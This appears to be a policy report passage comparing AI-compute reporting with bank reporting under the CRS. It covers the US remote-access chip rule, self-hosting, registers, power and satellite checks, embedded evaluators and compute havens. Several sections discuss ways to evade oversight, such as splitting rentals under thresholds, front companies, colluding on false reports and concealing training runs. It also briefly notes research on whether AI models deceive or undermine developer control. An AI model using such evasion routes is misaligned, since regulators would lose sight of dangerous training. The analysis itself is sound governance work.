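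Suppose a German operator owns 10,000 H100s and rents 500 to a Chinese company. This gives the company access to 7.9 million TPP, so no licence is necessary. If the company then takes another 300 chips, the total becomes:

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP.

The operator now needs an American licence, although the chips haven't moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explsays that BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within Germany. Whoever holds the chips is responsible, even if another company imported them. Putting 400 of the chips in Frankfurt and 400 in Dublin doesn't remove the licence requirement if the two sites share work and data as one system.

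A foreign product with only a small share of American parts often falls outside US export rules, but BIS has removed that exemption here, so a server built in Taiwan around Nvidia chips is covered. National Law Review points out that chips inside the United States are not covered, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could rent 8,000 H100s in Texas without triggering this rule. The 2024 proposal would have covered American operators at home, but it failed, and the new rule doesn't cover them there.

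BIS will judge licence applications case by case. It therefore treats rental more leniently than direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, which it normally refuses to license. One reason to be more lenient with rental is that an operator can cut off a tenant, as Egan and Heim point out.

### Whose customer is it?

The rule addresses one of the problems in the Megaspeed chain by taking into account where a customer's parent company is based. If Apex rents all 17,984 chips in the $445 million agreement, it has access to about 285 million TPP, nearly 24 times the limit. Apex is a Singapore company, but its parent, Alibaba, is headquartered in China. An operator that knows this needs a licence even if it can't find out who uses the chips beyond Apex. A computing version of the CRS could use the same test to stop a corporate group from hiding behind a foreign subsidiary.

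BIS also wanted the rule to cover chains in which the operator's direct customer has no Chinese owner. The preamble includes customers outside the restricted countries that train models for a company in one of them, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that operators and suppliers will have to check their customers more thoroughly.

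The last of these cases could be very broad. The French company rents 8,000 chips, or 127 million TPP, more than ten times the limit, but it needs no licence as long as it works for itself and for customers in Europe. If it sold a Chinese bank access to its chatbot, it would be providing a model to a company in a restricted country, and it is unclear how many of its chips would then count towards the limit. The operator might have to find out how much of the chatbot's traffic came from the bank, which only the French company could tell it.

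### When a data centre won't answer

A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. American export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape liability simply by not asking.

In a note to the new provision, BIS also expects a supplier to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and to be able to show it to officials. The information must cover whether companies or people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. National Law Review explains that BIS included ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

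A manufacturer in the position of Aivres, which sold servers to Speedmatrix, would now have to ask a data centre who its customers were and who owned them. A reseller that keeps its customers' names from its suppliers may no longer be able to buy chips.

The presumption pressures companies that stay silent. It is less effective against a convincing lie, because a supplier has no obvious reason to doubt a complete and plausible answer. An operator that has all the chips it needs also worries less about its supplier, but it must still obtain its own licence if it exceeds the limit.

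Banking has a precedent for this, though not in the CRS. A foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually needs an account at an American bank, which must check how the foreign bank guards against money laundering. If the American bank isn't satisfied, the foreign bank may lose access to dollars. Nvidia's chips give the United States similar leverage over data centres abroad, as long as operators have no good alternative.

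### A second limit, said to date from 2023

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret an October 2023 control that requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now says the control always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, accounting for more than half of the total computing. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that have broken the rule to report themselves.

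The two limits catch different data centres. In the table, one Chinese company rents H100s from each of three operators.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented by the Chinese company | Share of the total | Aggregate TPP | Which limit does it exceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | The 50% limit |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 79 million | The limit of 12 million TPP |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 60% | 190 million | Both |

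Nvidia told operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This advice resembles the older limit. An operator with 20,000 chips could follow Nvidia's advice and still exceed the new limit many times over.

Many companies had understood the law differently. Wiley's lawyers write that American export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access before November 2026, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS can reply that its 2009 opinion covered providing computing as a service, while the 2023 control covered the export of chips. The distinction is real, but an operator that read the opinion is unlikely to have guessed that its choice of customer could make an earlier shipment of chips illegal.

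### The exception for recommender systems

The new licence requirement does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows to each user. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify for this exception. If a Chinese retailer used 2,000 chips for recommendations by day and trained a language model on them at night, it would lose the exception.

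The supplier has to file a report with BIS to use the exception. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP the customer receives and the checks the supplier carried out. This is close to the allocation report that a bank-style scheme would need, since it links a customer's name to an amount of hardware. But it applies to the use that worries the US government least.

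Someone must also confirm that the customer is running a recommender system. The customer's bill doesn't show this, so the supplier has to rely on the customer's word or on the operator's measurements. Katten adds that BIS contradicts the exception in the preamble, where it writes that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. Katten advises companies to check before relying on the exception.

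### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to companies from restricted countries before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by then is not enough. An operator without a licence by that date may "face future export restrictions".

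BIS did not expressly define "significant volume" in this provision. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the limit of 12 million TPP. If so, the German operator that rents 500 chips to a Chinese company could continue as before. If BIS meant something lower, the operator might need a licence for an arrangement it could start today without one.

It is also unclear what this licence would permit. The rest of the rule applies when someone ships chips or changes their use. An operator that lawfully imported its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since has done neither since the rule took effect. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift for such an operator. The threat of losing future chips may make that question irrelevant in practice for an operator that plans to expand.

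### One customer or several?

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also does not make clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to unrelated Chinese customers. Suppose three such start-ups each rent 300 H100s from the German operator. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they have 14.2 million.

The rule's wording leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. The limit itself refers to "companies", which suggests a combined total, but in the rule's background section the Bureau of Industry and Security describes computing provided to "an entity". A combined total seems the more natural reading of the limit. It would also prevent a Chinese developer from evading the limit through several front companies. But a start-up's access would then depend on how many other Chinese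 customers its operator had.

If BIS counted each company separately, operators could sell blocks of 757 H100s, just under the limit. Banks' customers similarly kept cash transactions just under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Linked data centres are a further problem for large cloud companies, whose sites often share work and copy data to each other over long distances. An operator with 40 sites might have to treat them all as one. Morrison Foerster suggest that such operators consider keeping computing for customers from restricted countries separate from the rest.

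BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, only 29 days before existing services need their licences. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the aggregation method. By early December, much of the detailed published criticism had come from law firms, which advise the affected companies.

### Does the bureau have the authority?

The doubts about legal authority are more serious than the gaps in the wording, because they could undo part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argue that the new rule appears to extend that power to a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. They also point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Without that law,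 they consider it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

BIS defends the rule by calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It regulates chips, and American export regulations already count a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. The regulations have also long restricted otherwise lawful exports when the buyer intends a forbidden use, such as making weapons.

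This defence seems strongest for new shipments. The government can require a licence to export a chip, and asking who will use the chip is an ordinary part of deciding whether to grant one. The defence is weaker for chips that a foreign operator already owns, when all that has changed is who uses them over the internet.

A court might take a long time to decide. The 2018 act exempts the bureau's decisions from the procedure that companies normally use to challenge an American agency's rules. Operators also have good reason to comply in the meantime, because the bureau can blacklist a company and cut off its chip supply without first winning a case.

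A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected on different grounds, calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News. This objection does not apply to the CRS, because each government that exchanges data has agreed to do so.

### How close is this to bank reporting?

The table compares both American schemes with the CRS.

| | Banks under the CRS | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
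|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers? | Foreign residents, with few exceptions | Foreign customers who train large, potentially dangerous models | Companies with a headquarters or parent in a restricted country |
| Who files? | The bank | The operator | The supplier, or the company that holds the chips |
| What does the government receive? | A name and amounts of money, every year | A name and details of a training run, within 15 days | Licence applications, and reports on recommender systems |
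| What does the customer's home state receive? | The same data | Nothing | Nothing |
| What can happen to the customer? | It may owe tax | Nothing from the report alone | It may lose access to the chips |

The 2024 proposal was closer to bank reporting than the other one, because operators would have sent the government facts about named customers. But it covered only customers whose work looked dangerous, and the reports would have stayed in the United States.

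The 2026 rule is more like the rules against money laundering. Companies must find out who owns their customers, look for warning signs and decide whether to go ahead. They keep most of what they learn in their own files unless BIS asks for it. The rule also does not help France find out what the French company did in Malaysia, because it is not aimed at French companies.

The rule does require regular reports from some chip exporters. Alongside the limit on remote access, BIS introduced a licence requirement for shipments to five named countries, with an exemption for chips that go to companies headquartered in the United States. Exporters that use the exemption must report every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type,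 number and total processing performance (TPP) of the chips.

Like bank reports, these reports have fixed contents and a fixed date, and they do not depend on suspicion. But the exporter files them instead of the operator, and they record where the hardware went, not how much of it each customer later rented. A reporting scheme for rentals could still start from them, because they show which company received the chips.

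The rule may also make a bank-style report easier to produce. To stay within the limit, an operator has to know the ultimate owner of each large customer and the number and type of chips that the customer can use. Katten recommends that operators track the computing they allocate to each group of related customers across linked sites. An operator that does this already has most of an allocation report, apart from the dates. Requiring that operator to send those records to a regulator once a year would be a fairly small step, at least compared with requiring the same of an operator that has never checked its customers.

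An operator can comply with American export law by refusing every customer with Chinese connections, which leaves it little reason to measure what its other customers use. Operators that do collect records for that purpose may be reluctant to share them with other governments, particularly if the records show which Chinese companies they serve.

### Duties outside the United States

Elsewhere, Malaysia has announced the most relevant new duty. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government could then learn how many chips Speedmatrix had and compare that number with the company's electricity use. It would not learn that Apex was renting the chips unless the final duty goes further than the announcement.

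The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop and supply AI models. The French developer must therefore notify the European Commission of its training run, but the operator that rented out the chips has no matching duty. A separate EU law on energy efficiency requires data centres to file a yearly report if their computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. A server with eight H200s needs about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold is roughly 400 chips, and the law covers any site that could train a large model. However, the report is about the site's energy performance and does not identify its customers.

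Operators in China file quarterly capacity reports, which likewise describe their hardware, not their tenants. The Malaysian, European and Chinese duties are therefore all closer to an inventory of machines than to a bank's report on its customers. An inventory has the advantage of also covering owners who don't rent out their machines.

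## Who reports when a state or company runs its own machines?

Suppose the French company stops renting in Malaysia, buys 8,000 H100s and installs them in its own building. This is called self-hosting in policy work. At 40% utilisation, the chips can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year, ten times the EU threshold, but no cloud provider has a bill or contract to report.

A bank is useful to a tax authority because it keeps its own record of the customer's money and gains little by hiding it. Where no institution holds the wealth, the CRS doesn't work either. It misses cash in a safe, gold bars in a cellar and crypto-assets in a wallet that only the owner controls. The OECD's separate framework for crypto-assets narrows the last gap slightly. An exchange must report the total value that a customer moves to wallets the exchange can't link to another exchange or a bank, so the tax authority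 at least learns that the assets have left.

Tax authorities can tolerate these gaps because people with large savings usually keep most of them in financial institutions. But many of the largest AI developers own their machines or have close ties to the company that owns them.

### Who supplies the largest developers?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much computing five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of H100s.

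| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud companies, including its investor Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud companies, including its investors Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
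| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own company |

The three developers that get most of their computing from within their own corporate group used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 52%. This share is rough because Meta also rents some computing. Much of the remaining 48% came from cloud companies that had invested in the developers they supplied.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a list of the biggest owners would not identify the biggest training runs, because Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

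Self-hosting may become more common. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of their computing, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### When a company supplies itself

A law could require a company that runs its own machines to report as if it were its own customer. Heim and colleagues would include such companies in their scheme, and they write that a developer should not escape it by labelling its computing as internal. Google would then report the same information about Google DeepMind as about an outside customer, but nobody with an opposing interest would have checked the figures.

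Google probably has good figures on its own computing use. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips needs software to assign them to jobs, and that software can log how many chips each team used and for how long. Teams that compete for chips would also notice if the log credited their share to another team. But those teams all work for Google, and Google decides what to send to the regulator.

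The CRS offers no model for a state or company that runs its own machines. A bank does not report its own money under the standard, so tax authorities rely on the bank's tax return and on audits.

Outsiders find it hardest to estimate how much computing a developer uses when the company that owns the chips also uses them for other things. In Epoch AI's table, the high estimate is at least 2.5 times the low estimate for the developers inside Google and Meta, but only 1.3 times for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI attributes the wide ranges to uncertainty about how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products. SpaceXAI also relied on its own chips, but they were in a few well-known places and were used for little else at the time.

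A regulator could ask Google for its total computing use and each division's share, then check that the shares add up to the total. Google could still report a DeepMind training run under another division, but it could not easily leave the run out, because outsiders can estimate the total from chip purchases and electricity use.

### When the supplier has invested in the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so other companies bill them for computing. But when a developer that Microsoft, Amazon or Google has invested in grows, the investor's stake rises in value and it sells the developer more computing. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships. If an accurate report would delay a model's release, the cloud provider would share the loss.

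This is an argument about motive, and nobody appears to have shown that a supplier falsified such figures. The supplier's own shareholders and auditors also expect its revenue to match its invoices, but that check is weak for a single training run. At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, while Microsoft's yearly revenue exceeds $280 billion. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, so they could easily miss a run of that size recorded under the wrong customer's name.

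When a developer uses several suppliers, it is harder for it to hide its total computing use from a regulator, because all of them would have to cooperate. This helps the regulator less if the developer does its largest run with its closest partner. A supplier that competes with its customer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, has less reason to protect that customer, but the customer may not want a rival to know much about its work.

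Heim and colleagues propose more outside scrutiny of these partnerships, rules to keep suppliers independent of their customers and, if necessary, antitrust measures against the closest ties. A simpler step would be to require the supplier and the developer to report separately, with penalties for both if either report is false. The two reports would have to match, although partners willing to collude could arrange that.

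### When a government owns the machines

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 44,000 AMD accelerators, each about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. The US government uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. If its chips reached 40% utilisation on AI training, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a week.

The El Capitan supercomputer is publicly known, but governments have good reasons not to publish a complete list of their military machines. Epoch AI cautions that its data do not cover all the chips in the world, so the data cannot be used to estimate reliably what states own. Outside companies run some military computing. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, operate classified clouds for the American government. The companies know what the government uses, but secrecy laws would stop them from reporting it abroad.

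Under the CRS, governments, their wholly owned agencies, international organisations and central banks mostly do not have to report. Banks also do not report accounts held by these bodies, so a French bank does not report an account held by the government of Mauritius. These exemptions lose very little tax, because governments seldom owe income tax to one another.

Whether the same exemption would be harmless for computing depends on the scheme's purpose. If France only wants to know whether French companies obey AI rules, it can ignore El Capitan. If the scheme aims to track every model above a certain size because such models may be dangerous, a military model matters as much as a commercial one. The US Department of Energy, which owns El Capitan, would then be reporting to another part of its own government, so foreign states would have little reason to believe its reports.

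An exemption would also have to distinguish a government's own work from work it does for others. European companies get some of the computing time on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. A company using the whole machine could perform 10²⁵ operations in 12 days at 40% utilisation. Under the Common Reporting Standard, a state-owned bank that serves private customers doesn't count as an exempt government body, so it reports their accounts like any other bank. JUPITER's operator could likewise report the companies that use it, while the German government's own use stayed exempt.

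### Reports by the developers themselves

The French company's duties under the EU's AI Act are the same whether it rents its chips or owns them. Besides notifying the Commission of its training run, it must keep documents that state how much computing, time and energy the training took, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

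The developer writes these documents, but an official can test some of the figures against each other. For a common type of language model, the computing depends mainly on the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

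6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (6.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the French company reported these two numbers and a total of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the official would see at once that the figures didn't match. But a company that lied carefully would make them match, and the formula can't reveal a run that the company never mentions. The act also doesn't apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and its duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models that developers put on the EU market.

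American state laws require developers to report less about their computing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework, but the law does not require them to report the number of operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. Under both laws, developers count their own operations to determine whether they are covered.

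### Registers of clusters and chips

A register of computing clusters is based on hardware, so owners must appear in it even if they have no customers. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set up such a register by requiring companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations per second.

The trigger was very high. A cluster at the trigger speed, running at 40% utilisation, reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three days. Even El Capitan, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would have been below the trigger. Heim and colleagues acknowledged at the time that it would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. To catch every cluster that could reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a government would have to lower the trigger to about 3,250 H100s, a thirtieth of the level in the order.

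The owner of the machines also fills in the register, so an official needs another record to check it against. Chip sales records are probably the best option, because the seller must account for the money it was paid. Heim and colleagues suggest a chip registry, to which companies would report every sale and transfer of advanced chips. If Nvidia had sold the French company 8,000 H100s and the French company had listed 5,000 in the register, the French company would have to explain where the other 3,000 were.

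Without such a registry, outsiders have to guess who owns the chips, although a government could demand the sales invoices. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half between them using analysts' estimates and the companies' investment figures. Many chips also reach their owners through server makers, which makes sales harder to follow.

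Sales records work less well for companies that design their own chips. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly because of the chips it designs for itself. A sales registry would record the Nvidia chips that Google buys, but it could miss the ones Google designs and has made to order. To include those, the registry would have to track chips from the factory.

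Even a perfect registry would show only what the owner could do with its chips, as a rental bill does for a customer.

### Electricity and satellite images

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. Electricity is a large part of the reason. A self-hosting company normally buys it from a supplier, which meters it and wants to be paid for all of it. The electricity bill is therefore the record of a self-hosted cluster that most resembles a bank balance.

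Power capacity is a poor measure of computing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a factor of 9.5. It estimates that OpenAI's computing grew faster over the same period, by a factor of 17, because newer chips do more work per watt. An official who assumed that both grew at the same rate would have underestimated OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 by nearly half.

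Smaller clusters are also harder to notice. The 3,250 H100s that can reach the EU threshold in 90 days need about 4 megawatts, plus some for cooling, which is not much for an industrial site. A cluster of that size would still come under the EU's energy-reporting law for data centres, but that law exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. A company that generates its own power, as some AI developers do with gas turbines, may have no electricity bill to compare.

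Satellite images can reveal sites that an owner has left off a register. They show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, from which an analyst can roughly estimate how much electricity a site could use. They do not show who is using the chips, or for what. A 4-megawatt cluster would fit into one hall of an ordinary data centre without changing the building's exterior, and a government could put a larger one underground.

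### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors could check what satellites miss by counting servers, reading the meters and comparing both with the software log of which jobs ran on which chips. China's random inspections of machine rooms suggest that routine visits are practical, but finding a concealed training run is harder. If a company with 20 data centres hides a run in one of them and inspectors visit five at random, they have a one-in-four chance of picking the right building. Even then, they would have to arrive during the run or rely on the log being unaltered. Heim and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs as a possible way to check computing use without entering the building, but treat them as a subject for research.

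Employees may be better placed to expose a false report, because a large training run needs many engineers and lasts for weeks. SB 53 protects employees in California who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer who noticed that the chip-hours in a report were too low might not be protected. Other employees might not know enough to notice, for instance if the company had split a run between teams. In a military programme, an employee who spoke to a foreign regulator would probably be committing a crime.

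### Do the new outside evaluators check computing records?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes controls on matters such as cyberattacks and biological threats but mentions no audit of computing. The signatories include Google, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which together supply much of the computing for Anthropic and OpenAI.

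Anthropic has gone furthest, giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but may require narrowly defined redactions. METR might well come across computing records, since a risk team would probably want to know how large a model's training run was. But METR cannot see customer data or model architecture. If architecture includes the number of parameters, METR cannot use the formula above to check a reported total.

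UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice, while Anthropic gets six people. Bank examiners also work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR is there by agreement.

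OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, but not records of computing use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and could learn its size, but a regulator would also need to know about the runs that nobody chose to examine.

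Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its questions, set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), all concern whether models try to undermine their developers' control. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

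Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Their relationship resembles that between a developer and a cloud company that has invested in it.

These programmes don't audit chip-hours because they were designed to find out whether models are safe, but they could be extended to do so fairly cheaply. An evaluator who already has access to the systems could compare the total chip-hours in the job log with the electricity bill and the list of chips, and publish whether they matched. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by developers, and "we have reported all our large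 training runs" could be one of those claims.

### What about companies that own banks?

Heim and colleagues compare self-hosting to the problem financial regulators face when corporations run their own banks. They write that in-house computing may likewise need direct inspection. American law, for example, allows commercial companies to own industrial banks, and BMW has one in Utah. State and federal examiners inspect the bank itself. The law also limits how much such a bank may lend to the rest of its group and requires it to deal with the group on market terms.

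A similar rule for computing could require Google to put its data centres into a separate company that billed Google DeepMind for every chip-hour. Examiners would check those bills against the job log, the chip purchases and the electricity meters. This would probably work better than a self-written report, because Google would have to falsify several sets of records, some held by other companies.

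Examiners would still have less outside evidence to check than they have at a bank. BMW's bank has depositors and borrowers outside the BMW group, and other banks record the other side of many of its payments. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips, no outsider has a record of the job. The electricity supplier and the chip manufacturer can confirm how much computing was possible, but only Google's own records show what the computing was for.

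Direct inspection also requires an inspector with authority over the owner. A government can give itself that authority over Google or the French company. To inspect El Capitan, other states would need authority under a treaty, and the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into a nuclear weapons laboratory.

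## To which government would a data centre in a haven report?

A haven here is a jurisdiction that hosts AI computing but does not apply, or does not enforce, the rules other states have agreed on. No group of states has yet agreed on a reporting scheme for computing, so there are no havens today. But a country with many data centres and few rules could become one as soon as others agreed on a scheme.

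Banks report to the Mauritian tax authority, which passes the data to France, and each step needs a willing state. The OECD's *CRS Implementation Handbook* lists the requirements: rules on collecting and reporting the information, staff and computer systems that can handle it, a legal instrument between the two jurisdictions, and safeguards for confidentiality. France can't meet any of these requirements on Mauritius's behalf.

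A bank's location determines which authority it reports to. Suppose the woman's account is with the Mauritian branch of a British bank. The branch is part of the same company, but the CRS excludes foreign branches from a bank's reporting duties at home and treats each one as an institution of the country where it operates. The branch therefore reports to Mauritius. If Mauritius were outside the system, nobody would receive a CRS report on the account, even though staff at the head office in London could look up the balance.

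France can use the data because it taxes its residents on their income from anywhere in the world. AI laws often do not cover what a country's residents do abroad. If the French company trained a model in a haven and sold it only in Asia, France would probably have no rule to apply even if it received a perfect report, because the EU's duties mainly concern models on the EU market.

A computing version of the CRS would therefore need both an authority in the haven with the power to demand operators' records and a home state whose rules cover what its companies do abroad.

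### Four data centres in a haven

The table shows how far a report would get in four situations in which someone trains a large model on 8,000 rented chips.

| Operator and customer | Who could compel a report? | Who would receive it? | Where does the chain stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's branch rents to the French company | The haven, or the United States through the parent company | Whichever of them asked, and then France if they share it | At the branch if neither asks, or in Washington if the United States keeps the data |
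| A local operator rents to the French company | Only the haven | The haven, and then France if the two have an agreement | At the operator, if the haven doesn't ask |
| A local operator rents to a company that French developers have just formed in the haven | Only the haven | The haven | In the haven, which regards the customer as its own |
| The haven's government rents out its own machines | Nobody outside that government | The government itself | Inside the government |

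The American branch is the easiest to reach, because its parent is subject to American law and probably keeps the billing records centrally. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States could let its operators report directly to the government of an allied country where the customer is domiciled, perhaps on condition that the ally shares some information in return. The report on the French company would then go to France without passing through the haven. Under the CRS, by contrast, a bank reports only to its local tax authority.

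France has no power over the local operator, but it could demand the French company's invoices, or forbid French companies to rent from operators that don't report. A company that wanted to hide a training run might ignore both orders, but it would then have to explain a payment of about $23 million in its accounts, and France could look for that payment.

The newly formed company is harder to deal with, because even a cooperative haven would have no obvious government to send its report to. The CRS rule on the people who control shell companies wouldn't help, because a company that trains and sells AI models does real business. If the CRS were copied directly, the operator would treat the company as an ordinary local customer and report nothing.

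If the haven's government owns the machines, one part of that government would have to report to another. A foreign court could order the government to produce its records, if the rules on state immunity allowed this for commercial activity, but it could hardly enforce the order inside the haven. The companies that supply the government's chips would have more influence than the court.

### Which state is home?

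Whether the new company has a foreign home state depends on the legal test. Apex, which rents chips from Megaspeed, shows how much the answer can vary.

| Test | Home state of Apex | How could a company avoid the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Form a new company elsewhere, which may take only days |
| Its own headquarters | Singapore, if its managers really run it from there | Move the senior managers, or claim to have moved them |
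| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | China, where Alibaba has its headquarters | Divide the shares so that no company is clearly the parent |
| Residence of the controllers | Unclear, because Alibaba has many shareholders | Move the controllers, or put the shares in other people's names |

Incorporation is the easiest test to apply and to avoid. It can also produce strange results when applied to parent companies. Alibaba's listed parent, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which has no particular interest in Alibaba's AI work.

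American export rules mostly go by where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) adds physical location. Licence applicants must list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. This would include a foreign company's office in Shanghai.

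Ownership tests need a definition of "parent". According to Holland & Knight, the guidance in the November 2026 rule seems to take account of control as well as ownership. A founder with 20% of the shares can control a company if those shares carry most of the votes. The United States has also written a rule that would automatically extend its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That threshold is easier to apply than a test of control, but it gives owners a reason to stop at 49%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027.

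Asking where a company's controllers are resident would identify French developers who set up a company in a haven but still live in Paris. In a CRS form, ANAF, the Romanian tax authority, asks the people who control a company where they are tax resident and warns them that they may be resident in more than one country. If they are, the data goes to each of those countries under the CRS.

Sending computing reports to several governments would be riskier. Heim and colleagues expect states would be strongly tempted to misuse what they learned, because AI matters commercially and strategically. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies and citizens to help the intelligence services when told to. A report of only the customer's allocation would reveal less than one about the model, but a rival government could still learn from it that a developer was about to start a very large run.

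No single test works for both Apex and a start-up. The best test is probably where the ultimate parent has its headquarters for a corporate group, and where the controllers live for a company with no parent. But if the French developers moved to the haven with their company, the haven really would be their home, and European rules would then apply only when they sold the model in Europe.

### Orders to a parent company

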